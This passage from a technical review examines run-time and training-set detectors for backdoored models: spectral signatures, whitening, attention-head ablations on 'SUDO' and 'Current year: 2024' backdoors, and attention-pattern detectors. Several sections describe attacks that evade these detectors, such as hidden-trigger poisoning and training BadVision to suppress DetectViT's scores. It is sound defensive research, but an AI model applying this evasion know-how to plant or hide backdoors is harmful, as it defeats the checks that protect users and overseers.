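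The condition is harder to meet when triggers are rarer. The means must be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of inputs contain the trigger ($\varepsilon=5\%$), 24 when 1% do, and 245 when 1 in 10,000 do. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. Their finite-sample version uses 10 and requires a sample that grows with the number of dimensions and with $1/\varepsilon$.

In return, the lemma limits false alarms. At worst, the threshold flags a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean inputs and a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones. These two flagged groups each make up $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the pool, so at least half of the flagged inputs are poisoned, however rare the trigger is. That would be an excellent result for a run-time detector, but few triggers are likely to shift activations by 245 standard deviations.

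### What happened on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class and trained a ResNet, a standard image classifier. In two of the experiments they recorded the singular values of the activations with and without the poisoned images:

| Images in the pool | First singular value | Second singular value |
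|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 |
| Birds and marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 |
| Cats and marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 |

In both cases, the first singular value rose far more than the second, as expected if the poisoned images create their own direction.

The published figures also allow a rough check of the lemma. Adding the planes moved the mean activation by 6.19. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, as in the paper's plots, the bird and plane means were about 68 apart. This separation adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, or about 384. The largest variance among the birds alone was $1{,}194^2/5{,}000$, or about 285, so the trigger direction should lead, and it did. Yet the squared distance between the means was only about 4,600, while the lemma requires at least 18,800. The method can therefore work even when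 the lemma's condition is far from met, and comparing the added variance with the largest clean variance is a more useful guide.

The filter removed nearly all the poisoned images in the main results, which cover eight attacks, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. It removed every poisoned image in nine of these 16 settings, and with 500 poisoned images it missed at most seven. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Poisoned images were easier to find when the network had learned the backdoor better. The filter removed all of them in the eight settings where the attack success rate before filtering was at least 97.9%. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, and this was also the weakest backdoor, with an attack success rate of 74% before filtering.

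The same decomposition failed on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the mark. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean class more varied. With "pets" as the target, the filter still removed every poisoned image. This is a mild test because a network that isn't trained to distinguish cats from dogs may represent them similarly, while a chat model has to distinguish between topics.

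Labels also help by letting the method fit each class separately, which removes the differences between classes that would otherwise account for much of the variance. Prompts to a chat model come without labels, so a pooled fit on head outputs has to separate the trigger from all the other differences between prompts.

### A worked case: topic against trigger

Suppose a head's clean outputs have a variance of 9 along one direction, which reflects the topic of the prompt, and a variance of 1 along every other direction. The trigger shifts the output by $m$ at right angles to the topic direction and changes nothing else. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pooled inputs contain the trigger, the variance along the topic direction stays at 9, and the variance along the trigger direction becomes

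$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2.$$

We set $m=6$, so the trigger moves the output by six clean standard deviations. The AUROCs below assume Gaussian outputs and a detector that keeps one direction and flags inputs with large projection scores.

| Share of trigger inputs | Variance along topic | Variance along trigger | First singular direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 2.71 | Topic | 0.50 |
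| 40% | 9 | 9.64 | Trigger | 0.80 |

When 5% of inputs contain the trigger, the detector ranks prompts by how extreme their topic is, which is unrelated to the trigger. The trigger direction is the leading singular direction only when $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2$ exceeds 8, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs containing the trigger and $m$ is the shift it causes, in standard deviations. For $m=6$, this requires more than a third of the inputs to contain the trigger. Since $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is at most 1/4, a trigger with $m$ below about 5.7 cannot meet the condition at any $\varepsilon$. The required shift is 13 standard deviations when 5% of inputs contain the trigger, and 283 when 1 in 10,000 do.

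Even when 40% of the inputs contain the trigger and the fit finds the right direction, the AUROC is only 0.80. The two groups lie on opposite sides of the pooled mean, with the centre of the clean outputs 2.4 away and the centre of the trigger outputs 3.6 away. The projection score squares these distances, so it loses the sign that distinguishes the groups. The signed component along the same direction would separate them almost perfectly. A defender who suspects a large share of trigger inputs should therefore plot the signed components and look for two clusters.

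Keeping a second direction helps at 5%, because in this example the trigger direction comes second. Trigger inputs then have an average projection score of 42.5, compared with 10.1 for clean ones. But topic still affects the score, and about 3% of clean inputs score above the average trigger input. Real activations have many directions of ordinary variation, so the trigger direction could rank twentieth or two-hundredth.

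A trusted fit avoids the competition between topic and trigger. Its mean and variances come from clean inputs alone, so a trigger input lies six standard deviations from the mean whether triggers make up 5% of traffic or 40%. But the fit does not identify the trigger direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums over all 128 coordinates of a head, and ordinary variation across them obscures the shift, so it would still miss more than half of the trigger inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

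### An attack that leaves no signature

An attacker can also keep the two means close together. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) poisoned an image classifier without showing it the trigger during training. They slightly changed the pixels of a target-class image until its activations resembled those of a source-class image with the trigger patch. The result still looked like the target class and carried the correct label. The victim then trained the last layer of an existing network, AlexNet, to tell the two classes apart. The classifier was 44% accurate on new source-class images with the patch, compared with 99% for one trained without the poison.

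Saha and colleagues gave the spectral signatures filter an advantage by running it only on the class that contained the poison, which had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. The filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores. In eight of ten pairs of classes, all 135 were clean. In the other two, they included 55 and 8 poisoned images. Random removal would have caught about 15 on average, so in most pairs the poisoned images scored lower than typical clean ones.

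Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between clean and poisoned activations. Their training procedure may contribute to this, because it trained only the last layer on the poisoned data and so could not make the activations in earlier layers amplify the trigger the way training did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The same concern applies to any backdoor introduced by fine-tuning only a few late layers of a language model, because a detector that reads earlier layers would record activations that the backdoor never changed.

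However, this test used poisoned training images, which do not contain the patch. A run-time detector would examine images with the patch, and the experiment did not measure how far those images lie from clean images along the leading directions.

### Whitening

At 5%, the trigger in the worked case loses only because topics vary more. Whitening takes this advantage away by rescaling the activations so that clean inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. If $C$ is the clean covariance matrix and $\mu$ the clean mean, the whitened vector is

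$$C^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

In the example, whitening divides the topic coordinate by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The pooled variance at $\varepsilon=5\%$ is then 1 along the topic and still 2.71 along the trigger, so the first singular direction points at the trigger.

The squared length of a whitened vector is its squared Mahalanobis distance, which sums over all 128 directions. The second decomposition improves on this by finding the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary more than clean ones do, so the score can use that direction alone.

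Whitening requires the covariance of the clean inputs, and a defender with only a mixed pool does not have it. Using the pooled covariance instead does not expose the trigger, because it sets the variance along every direction to 1, including the trigger's. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which studies models that many parties train together, points out that a decomposition after this whitening would find the poisoned direction only by chance.

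SPECTRE, a filter for poisoned training sets, gets around this with a robust estimate of the covariance, meaning one that a small group of unusual points cannot distort much. It then replaces the projection score with a version of a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

$$\tau(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}U(h-\mu).$$

Here $h$ and $\mu$ are column vectors, $\mu$ is the mean of the data being scored, and the matrix $U$ divides a total weight of 1 among perpendicular directions. Putting all the weight on the first singular direction gives the projection score with $k=1$, and equal weights give the squared length up to a constant factor. The method chooses $U$ between these extremes, so that directions of high variance get more weight but no single direction gets all of it. This should help if an attacker uses several triggers, each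 with its own direction.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic image sets made to stand in for larger ones and found its results too inconsistent across datasets to rely on.

A service with a trusted sample could skip robust estimation by whitening with that sample and then decomposing its live traffic. This would solve the problem of topic variance but not of rare triggers. With $m=6$ and 1 trigger input in 10,000, the whitened variance along the trigger direction is only 1.0036. Sampling noise is much larger. If 5,000 vectors with 128 coordinates were drawn from a distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance in any direction would still be about 1.35.

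### How many directions to keep

If the trigger's rank depends on how common it is, a filter should need more directions when poisoned examples are rare. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models that summarise Python functions. The triggers were dead code or renamed variables, and they made the model output a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely from disk. Le and colleagues filtered the training data using between 1 and 50 singular directions, retrained the model, and again measured the attack success rate, which was 100% in every case without a filter.

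| Poisoned share of training data | Average attack success rate after filtering, 1 to 3 directions | Average attack success rate after filtering, 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At 1%, the difference is very large. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions gave slightly better results, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

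The columns can be compared with each other, but the rows can't, because the filter removed 10% or 15% of the data regardless of the poisoning rate. At a 1% poisoning rate, that is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples, while at a 10% rate it leaves little or no room for error. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to plant the backdoor, so a filter that caught nine tenths of the poisoned examples at the 10% rate could still leave enough to plant it. This makes a training filter look worse than a run-time detector with the same accuracy, since the detector would still stop nine in ten trigger inputs.

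No single setting was best, and the usual choice of ten directions was suboptimal in six of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. For one type of trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the best setting reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 4.3%, but at 10% even the best setting left it at 99%. Finding these settings meant retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

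The main experiments used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older transformers. Le and colleagues also ran a small check on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model that generates text from left to right, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Using 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but left it at 100% for the third. All the rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have included only a handful of examples.

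If the trigger barely shifts the activations, changing the number of directions may not help. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* applied the filter to CodeT5 models with harmless backdoors that serve as proof of ownership. For the paper's own watermarking method on one summarisation dataset, with the trigger in 5% of the examples, only 4.4% to 6.6% of the examples the filter flagged contained it, which is about what random selection would give. The paper attributes this to weak triggers that hardly change the distribution of the activations.

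### How low-rank are attention outputs?

Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank for attention outputs of about 60% of the full dimension. This suggests that the outputs vary along many directions, which weakens the case for keeping only a few. They also tested how many directions the model needs to work. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the attention output with its projection onto the first $n$ singular directions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Recovering 99% of the performance lost by setting the attention output to zero took 39.1% of the directions. The same test required 95.3% of the directions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

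Attention outputs are therefore low-rank by comparison, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions, 39.1% is still about 1,600 directions. A trusted fit that keeps only ten directions leaves nearly all of these in the remainder, where their ordinary variation adds noise to the reconstruction error.

The contrast with the residual stream also has exceptions. For Qwen3-8B on computer code, Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of 2,410 for the attention output and 2,000 for the residual stream. In every case they report, though, the attention output has a lower effective rank than the MLP output. This is partly because the output projection $W^O$ compresses the concatenated head outputs. If a detector records head outputs before $W^O$, their effective rank is therefore likely to be higher than the values reported for the attention output.

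Other research gives a very different impression of how low-rank attention is. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, report that the queries and keys in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters have about 0.1% of their maximum rank, and the values about 0.5%. These are inputs to the attention calculation, not head outputs, and the measure is also different. The stable rank compares the total variance with the variance along the leading direction:

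$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank of about 88. The stable rank is small whenever one direction dominates, even if the others together account for half the variance. Ramasinghe and colleagues use the stable rank to motivate compressing the data that computers exchange during training. For a detector, a low stable rank may only mean that one ordinary source of variation is very large, and the worked case shows how such a source can keep the trigger from being the leading direction.

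None of these measures shows where a trigger's direction ranks. Wang and colleagues used ordinary text. A direction that the model uses only when the trigger is present would add almost nothing to the variance or the prediction loss on such text. In a trusted fit it would probably rank among the last directions, so a defender could keep well over a thousand directions and still have the trigger in the remainder. In a pooled fit it could rank anywhere, depending on the share of trigger inputs and the size of the shift.

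Wang and colleagues also decomposed ten million activations of the whole attention layer, taken from all positions in the text. A detector that uses one head's output at the last token of a few hundred prompts works with a much smaller matrix, in which ten directions out of 128 may account for much of the variance. $k$ should be chosen from the spectrum of that matrix, measured on clean prompts like those the service receives.

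## Do backdoors work through attention heads?

No choice of $k$ will help detect a trigger that barely changes the head outputs. Attention heads must carry the effect of an early trigger to the last token, but a few heads or many could carry it, and their outputs could change a little or a lot. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter the outputs of particular heads and check whether the backdoor still works.

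### Switching heads on and off

Yu and colleagues ran such experiments on three backdoors in each of their two models. Two were the refusal after "Current year: 2024" and the harmful answers after "SUDO". In the third, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a sports story made the model label it "World". This worked on 100% of trigger inputs in Llama-2 and 92% in Qwen-2.5.

The researchers first checked whether the trigger could be detected from the model's activations. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and trained classifiers for every layer on labelled clean and trigger inputs. From the first layer onwards, the classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on new inputs.

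The classifiers' accuracy on residual stream activations supports the head-output proposal less than it seems to. The classifiers were neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units and support vector machines with an RBF kernel. Both can learn curved boundaries, so their accuracy does not show that a linear probe or a singular direction would work. The residual stream also includes the MLP outputs, so the signal need not come from the heads. Adding a phrase to a prompt changes the activations of any model, even one without a backdoor, which may explain the high accuracy in the early layers.

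To find the heads that matter, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's projected output at the last token over a set of trigger inputs. They then ran the model on a clean prompt, replaced that one head's output with the average, and measured how much more likely the planted answer became. If $x$ is the clean prompt, $y'$ the planted answer, $|y'|$ its length in tokens, $a_i$ the projected output of head $i$ and $\bar a_i$ its average over trigger inputs, the effect of the head is

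$$P(y'\mid x,\ a_i=\bar a_i)^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

The exponent converts the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long and short answers are comparable. The strongest head they single out, in layer 30 of Llama-2 with the refusal backdoor, raised this average by about 0.2. For a ten-token answer, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the probability of the whole answer from about 6 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so one head can make the planted answer much more likely while still leaving it improbable.

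Most heads had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues ranked the heads by average effect and set the outputs of the top heads to zero on trigger inputs. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, into a single "backdoor vector". They subtracted this vector from the residual stream at the last token of trigger inputs, or added it on clean inputs, one layer at a time. The table gives the attack success rates, with the vector applied at its best layer.

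| Model and backdoor | No change | Top 16 heads set to zero | Top 32 heads set to zero | Vector subtracted | Vector added to clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, "SUDO" | 76% | 8% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5, news label | 92% | 60% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5, refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
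| Qwen-2.5, "SUDO" | 79% | 67% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of this work listed by the ICML 2026 conference, Yu, Zhou and colleagues say that removing about 3% of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. That is true in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. Removing heads had almost no effect on the refusal backdoor in Qwen-2.5.

The vector worked better. As a control, Yu and colleagues built vectors from ten random sets of 32 heads, and these produced the planted behaviour on at most 7% of clean inputs on average. The selected heads therefore output something specific to the backdoor. However, the vector had its largest effects when added at early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27, although the strong head in the refusal backdoor is in layer 30. Adding the vector early gives the model information it would normally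 compute much later, so the experiment shows a way to control the backdoor but not how the trigger normally activates it.

When the trigger still works after 32 heads have been set to zero, other heads may be carrying the same information. That would make the backdoor harder to remove but could make it easier to detect, since the trigger would affect more heads. However, detection depends on how far the trigger shifts each head's output relative to its normal variation between clean prompts, which these experiments do not measure. A shift large enough to change the answer could still be small compared with the differences between topics.

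### Is the backdoor gone when the attack success rate falls?

An independent replication of the refusal experiments on both models got similar attack success rates. This metric counts only one exact refusal sentence as a success, so the replication also checked whether each answer was a refusal in any wording. With 32 heads set to zero, Llama-2 gave the exact sentence on about 65% of trigger inputs but still refused on about 99% of them. Many answers began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", so the metric didn't count them.

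The vector also looked less effective when measured by how many good answers came back. Subtracting it removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen-2.5 by attack success rate, but the figures were 46% and 28% by good answers recovered. In Qwen-2.5, setting just two heads to zero made answers to clean prompts worse.

Some of the selected heads may therefore control the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse. A detector that uses the outputs of such heads could flag any prompt that the model is about to refuse, including harmful requests that contain no trigger. Testing for this would require clean prompts that the model also refuses.

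Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found a much larger effect from single heads in the same Qwen model, with nearly the same trigger phrase. In their case study, the model had to judge the sentiment of a text, and the trigger made it start its answer with "Aha". They flattened a head's attention weights, giving every token up to the current one the same weight, rather than setting the head's output to zero. Flattening stops the head from selecting tokens but still lets information through. In the layers that mattered most, flattening a single head lowered the attack success rate by 40% to 43%.

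The range is oddly narrow. If one head carried the trigger's effect, flattening it should matter far more than flattening its neighbours. Similar drops for all the heads suggest that they work only in combination, or that the intervention disrupts the layer in general. The result is better evidence that these layers matter than that any particular head does.

### Attention weights and head outputs

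Several detectors use the attention weights $A_i$ and ignore the head outputs $Z_i=A_iV_i$. The weights show which tokens a head takes information from, while the output also depends on the value vectors of those tokens. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the year in "Current year: 2024". If its attention weights are the same for "Current year: 2023", the outputs still differ, because the two years have different value vectors. The weights can also change without changing the output, if weight moves between two tokens with the same value vector.

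Two heads with similar attention weights can still produce different outputs, because each head computes its values with its own matrix. A finding about attention weights therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a singular value decomposition of head outputs.

A simple model connects the two. Let $z$ be a head's output at the last token of a clean prompt, and suppose that adding a trigger leaves the queries, keys and values of all other tokens unchanged. If the trigger receives weight $w$ and has value vector $v^*$, the softmax scales down all other weights by the same factor, and the new output is

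$$z' = (1-w)z + wv^*.$$

This moves the mean output towards $v^*$, but it also shrinks the normal variation between prompts by a factor of $1-w$. If $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance of $v^*$ from the clean mean and the head has $d$ coordinates, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a trigger input is

$$(1-w)^2d + w^2D^2.$$

For a head with 128 coordinates, the expected score exceeds the threshold of 168 when $D$ is above about 18 if the weight $w$ is 0.7, or above about 80 if $w$ is 0.1. For comparison, a typical clean output is about 11 from the mean.

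If $v^*$ were also about 11 from the mean, a weight of 0.7 would give trigger inputs an expected score of about 74, well below the clean average of 128. They would look more typical than clean inputs, because the trigger would have replaced most of the content that makes prompts differ. A detector that flags only high scores would miss them, so it makes sense to check for unusually low scores too. Real triggers also change the activations of later tokens, so these figures are only a rough guide.

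### What triggers do to attention weights

Lyu found that a small set of attention heads in backdoored BERT classifiers put far more weight on the trigger than on other tokens. The weight on the trigger varied a lot between heads.

If several heads concentrate on the same trigger, their attention patterns should become more alike. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, tested this in Llama-2 with three kinds of backdoor. They compared heads' attention weights from the generated tokens to the prompt tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. On clean inputs, the cut-off for the most similar 1% of head pairs was between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on the backdoor. On trigger inputs, it was between 0.97 and 0.995.

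These measurements need generated tokens, so a detector that relies on them cannot block an input before the model starts to answer. The planted answer might also cause some of the similarity. If a backdoor always produces the same short answer, attention during that answer may differ from attention during a normal one, regardless of how the heads processed the trigger. Clean inputs that lead to the same answer would be a useful control.

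Jin and colleagues used the similarity to find suspicious heads, then retrained them. On text-generation tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 86–99% to 9–26%. The reduction supports the idea that the selected heads matter, but it does not measure an input detector's true and false positive rates.

In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) show that a signal in a few heads can easily disappear. They studied models that take images and text, and measured attention from the first token of the answer to the system prompt, the image and the user's question. On trigger inputs, a few heads in the later layers moved attention away from the system prompt, and a few others moved attention towards it.

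Liu and colleagues used these shifts to filter training sets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. For every head, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the amount of attention on the system prompt. They then selected the later-layer heads in which a small group of examples stood out most clearly, and combined their votes. This method requires no labels, but it needs enough poisoned examples to form a visible group.

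They scored the filter with F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 100%. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, F1 was 95% to 99% across three models. It fell to between 15% and 43% when they averaged over all heads in each layer instead of selecting heads. Averaging head outputs before a decomposition could hide a trigger in the same way.

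The method also detected text triggers. F1 was 100% in all three models when the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of the question, and 88% to nearly 100% when it was a sentence structure. Every backdoor produced the same answer, "Backdoor Attack!", so the late heads may have been responding partly to the answer the model was about to give.

### A run-time detector for images

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, built a detector for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them like tokens. A special summary token collects information from the patches, and the detector examines how each head distributes that token's attention. It uses two scores:

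- **Agreement between heads** is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of all pairs of heads in a layer.
- **Uneven concentration** is the variance, across the heads in a layer, of the entropy of their attention weights. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention widely.

For each score, the detector takes the highest value over all layers and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations above the average for a calibration set, which can be as small as 128 unrelated images.

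| Attack | Type of trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | Several patches | 91% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96% | 3.0% |

Patch triggers made most heads attend to the same place, so measuring agreement between heads was enough to detect nearly all of them. This measure detected none of the BadVision triggers, which made some heads spread their attention across the image and others concentrate on a few patches. Only the second score detected this pattern. A detector that looks for one kind of abnormality could therefore miss another kind of trigger entirely.

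The false positive rate depended on the calibration images. For BadCLIP it was 0.17% with photographs of plants and animals but 8.5% with photographs of food. The true positive rate was 100% in both cases.

The TrojViT result also shows that detecting a trigger does not reveal where the backdoor is. TrojViT leaves the image encoder, including all its attention heads, unchanged and places the backdoor in the final classifier. The detector flags the trigger patches because the attacker designs them to attract attention, so it would presumably flag the same patches in a model with no backdoor.

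Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep the scores low. BadViT remained fully detectable when its attacker suppressed only the agreement score, because concentration then became uneven. For BadVision, suppressing the second score reduced detection from 96% to zero and the attack success rate from 99% to 35%. Huang and colleagues call the signals unavoidable because evading them weakens the attack, but the weakened BadVision attack still succeeded 35% of the time and was never detected.

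### Evidence for the MLP layers

Earlier work located backdoors mainly outside the attention heads. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied very small three-layer transformers and then GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). The small models learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words, but one positive trigger word made them switch to negative words. In GPT-2 Medium, a three-word trigger phrase led to toxic text.

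One study replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the small models, doing this to any MLP stopped the model from producing negative words after the trigger, but replacing the second layer's attention block did not weaken the backdoor. In GPT-2 Medium, the original attack success rate was only 29%. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3 or 4 lowered it to between 13% and 19%, while replacing the attention block in the same layers lowered it only to 25% or 26%.

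Lamparth and Reuel then tested whether a few directions could stand in for a whole MLP. They collected its outputs on test inputs with and without the trigger, found their principal components $u_1,\dots,u_r$, and replaced the MLP with

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}s_i\,(u_i\cdot h)\,u_i.$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and the scaling factors $s_i$ are the only numbers to tune. In the simplest small model, one component was enough to restore the backdoor. On trigger inputs, 35% of the model's ten most likely next words were negative, the same share as before the replacement. This match is expected, because Lamparth and Reuel had tuned $s_1$ to reproduce the original behaviour. The more informative result is that the model still behaved almost correctly on the other test inputs, although it became worse at predicting the training data.

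The method was less successful in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their average outputs lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 12%. Using two components for each MLP raised the rate only to 19%, and with different scaling factors it fell to 7%. These directions therefore influenced the backdoor but did not fully account for it.

This is weaker evidence against a role for attention heads than it seems. In the tests on small models, the trigger was the last word of the input, so the MLPs could act on it directly without its effect having to move to another position. In a longer prompt, heads would have to carry that effect forward. Replacing one attention block at a time can also miss this role if heads in several layers carry the same information.

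Lamparth and Reuel also concluded that the small models needed their attention heads, but that backdoor training did not have to change them. Head outputs can therefore reveal a backdoor even if training changed only the MLPs. An early MLP may write something new into the residual stream at the trigger's position, and an unchanged head may then copy it to the last token.

### Concentrated and spread-out triggers

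Attention heads can concentrate on one place when the trigger is short, but not when it is a phrase or a sentence structure. Yu and colleagues found that setting eight heads in Llama-2 to zero lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 12% for "SUDO", but only from 100% to 95% for the inserted sentences and to 99% for the year phrase. This fits the idea that longer triggers involve more heads.

The pattern differs in Qwen-2.5, where setting 32 heads to zero reduced the attack success rate much more for the sentence triggers than for "SUDO". The backdoors also differed in planted behaviour and trigger position, so trigger length may not explain the results even in Llama-2.

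Other evidence is suggestive but indirect. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a nine-token trigger to about ten early heads, each responsible for at most about 3% of the effect, but they had no one-token trigger for comparison. Jin and colleagues tested PURE, an older defence that removes heads whose attention drifts to a single token. On BERT sentiment classifiers, PURE lowered the attack success rate to 17% for a word trigger but only to 35% for a sentence-structure trigger.

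Spreading a backdoor's effect across several heads makes it harder to detect, even if the total effect is the same. Suppose a trigger shifts one head's output by ten standard deviations. This raises the expected squared Mahalanobis distance from 128 to 228, well past the threshold of 168. If ten heads share the same total squared shift equally, the expected squared distance for each head rises only to 138. Concatenating all 32 heads in a layer does not solve the problem, because their ordinary variation still hides the shift. Detection would require knowing which heads to combine or which direction to measure along.

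### Which backdoors could a head-level detector see?

The best case for detection is a short, fixed trigger that comes well before the end of the prompt and receives a large share of the attention in a few heads. "SUDO" in Llama-2 may be an example, since so few heads account for most of its effect. The trigger's value vector must also differ from those heads' usual outputs. An odd word probably meets this condition more easily than "2024", which resembles other years unless the backdoor training changed how the model represents it.

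The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that late heads can reveal triggers that are phrases, sentence structures or styles, even though these have no single token to find. Detection should work best when the planted answer is very different from normal answers, and may work less well when the backdoor only changes the tone. Jin and colleagues' repair, which relies on similar attention patterns, left attack success rates of 17% to 26% for backdoors that steered sentiment, compared with 9% to 15% for those that caused refusals. They suggest that a change of tone affects word choice throughout the answer without concentrating attention anywhere.

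*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some of the heads that process language-switching triggers also represent the output language in normal use. A detector that monitors those heads could raise false alarms when a user switches language, unless its clean sample includes examples of this.

There may be nothing distinctive to find when the trigger is a property that every prompt has. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by input length. An analysis of which tokens influenced the output picked out the rare word "cf" when that was the trigger, but with the length trigger it picked out the region around the point where the text became long enough. Head outputs may well change with length, but they do so in a clean model too, and a detector that flagged every long prompt would have little use.

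Detection also depends on where the backdoor is. Heads in layers before the backdoor can still expose a strange trigger, as the TrojViT patches show, but a detector that reads only those heads would not distinguish a harmless-looking trigger phrase from ordinary text.

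## How well do detectors without labelled triggers work?

No published study appears to have applied singular value decomposition to the head outputs of a backdoored language model and scored inputs with the result. The available evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns jailbreak prompts instead of triggers, and most concerns the residual stream instead of head outputs.

A few studies share part of the design. The detectors of Huang et al., Liu et al. and Jin et al. use attention weights rather than head outputs. Lamparth and Reuel computed principal components of a backdoored model's activations, but used them to edit the model. *TEN-GUARD* (2024) applies tensor decompositions to activations to decide whether a network has a backdoor, not whether an input has a trigger. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run-time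 monitor that tracks how the residual stream changes from layer to layer, without examining individual heads.

Results for the residual stream could understate or overstate how well a detector would work on attention head outputs. The residual stream's other contents may hide a trigger that stands out in one head, or reveal one that barely changes the heads.

### Attention outputs and jailbreak prompts

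The closest test is the 2025 study by Kadali and Papalexakis, which applied CP decomposition to attention outputs. They ran 240 prompts through GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and 400 through Mamba-2, a model that uses a recurrent component called a mixer instead of attention. The prompts, each labelled "jailbreak" or "benign", came from a public collection.

"Detecting Backdoor Inputs in Transformers by Low-Rank Decomposition of Attention Head Outputs" decomposes the attention outputs of six layers separately and trains ordinary classifiers on the resulting prompt weights. Each classifier trains on four fifths of the prompts and is tested on the rest, in rotation. The paper does the same with the hidden states (the residual stream after each layer). The table gives F1 scores for GPT-J with two of the four classifiers: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision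 trees, and a linear support vector machine (SVM).

| Layer | Attention output, random forest | Attention output, linear SVM | Hidden state, random forest | Hidden state, linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.5% | 77.1% | 67.5% | 52.9% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 77.1% | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 90.0% | 77.1% | 69.6% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 77.1% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| 26 | 94.5% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| 27 | 90.1% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 93.3% |

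The random forest did better with attention outputs than with hidden states in five of the six layers, often by a wide margin. This is the best available evidence that attention outputs are useful for detecting backdoor inputs.

The linear SVM's F1 score was exactly 77.1% in all six layers, which suggests that it made the same predictions whatever the activations were. A classifier that called every prompt a jailbreak would get this score if about 63% of the prompts were jailbreaks, but the paper does not give the proportions. The scale of the features may be the cause, since it affects a linear SVM but not a random forest. The result therefore does not show whether any single direction separates the two groups. In the middle layers of Mamba-2, the linear SVM reached about 93%, as good as the random forest, but Mamba-2 has no attention heads.

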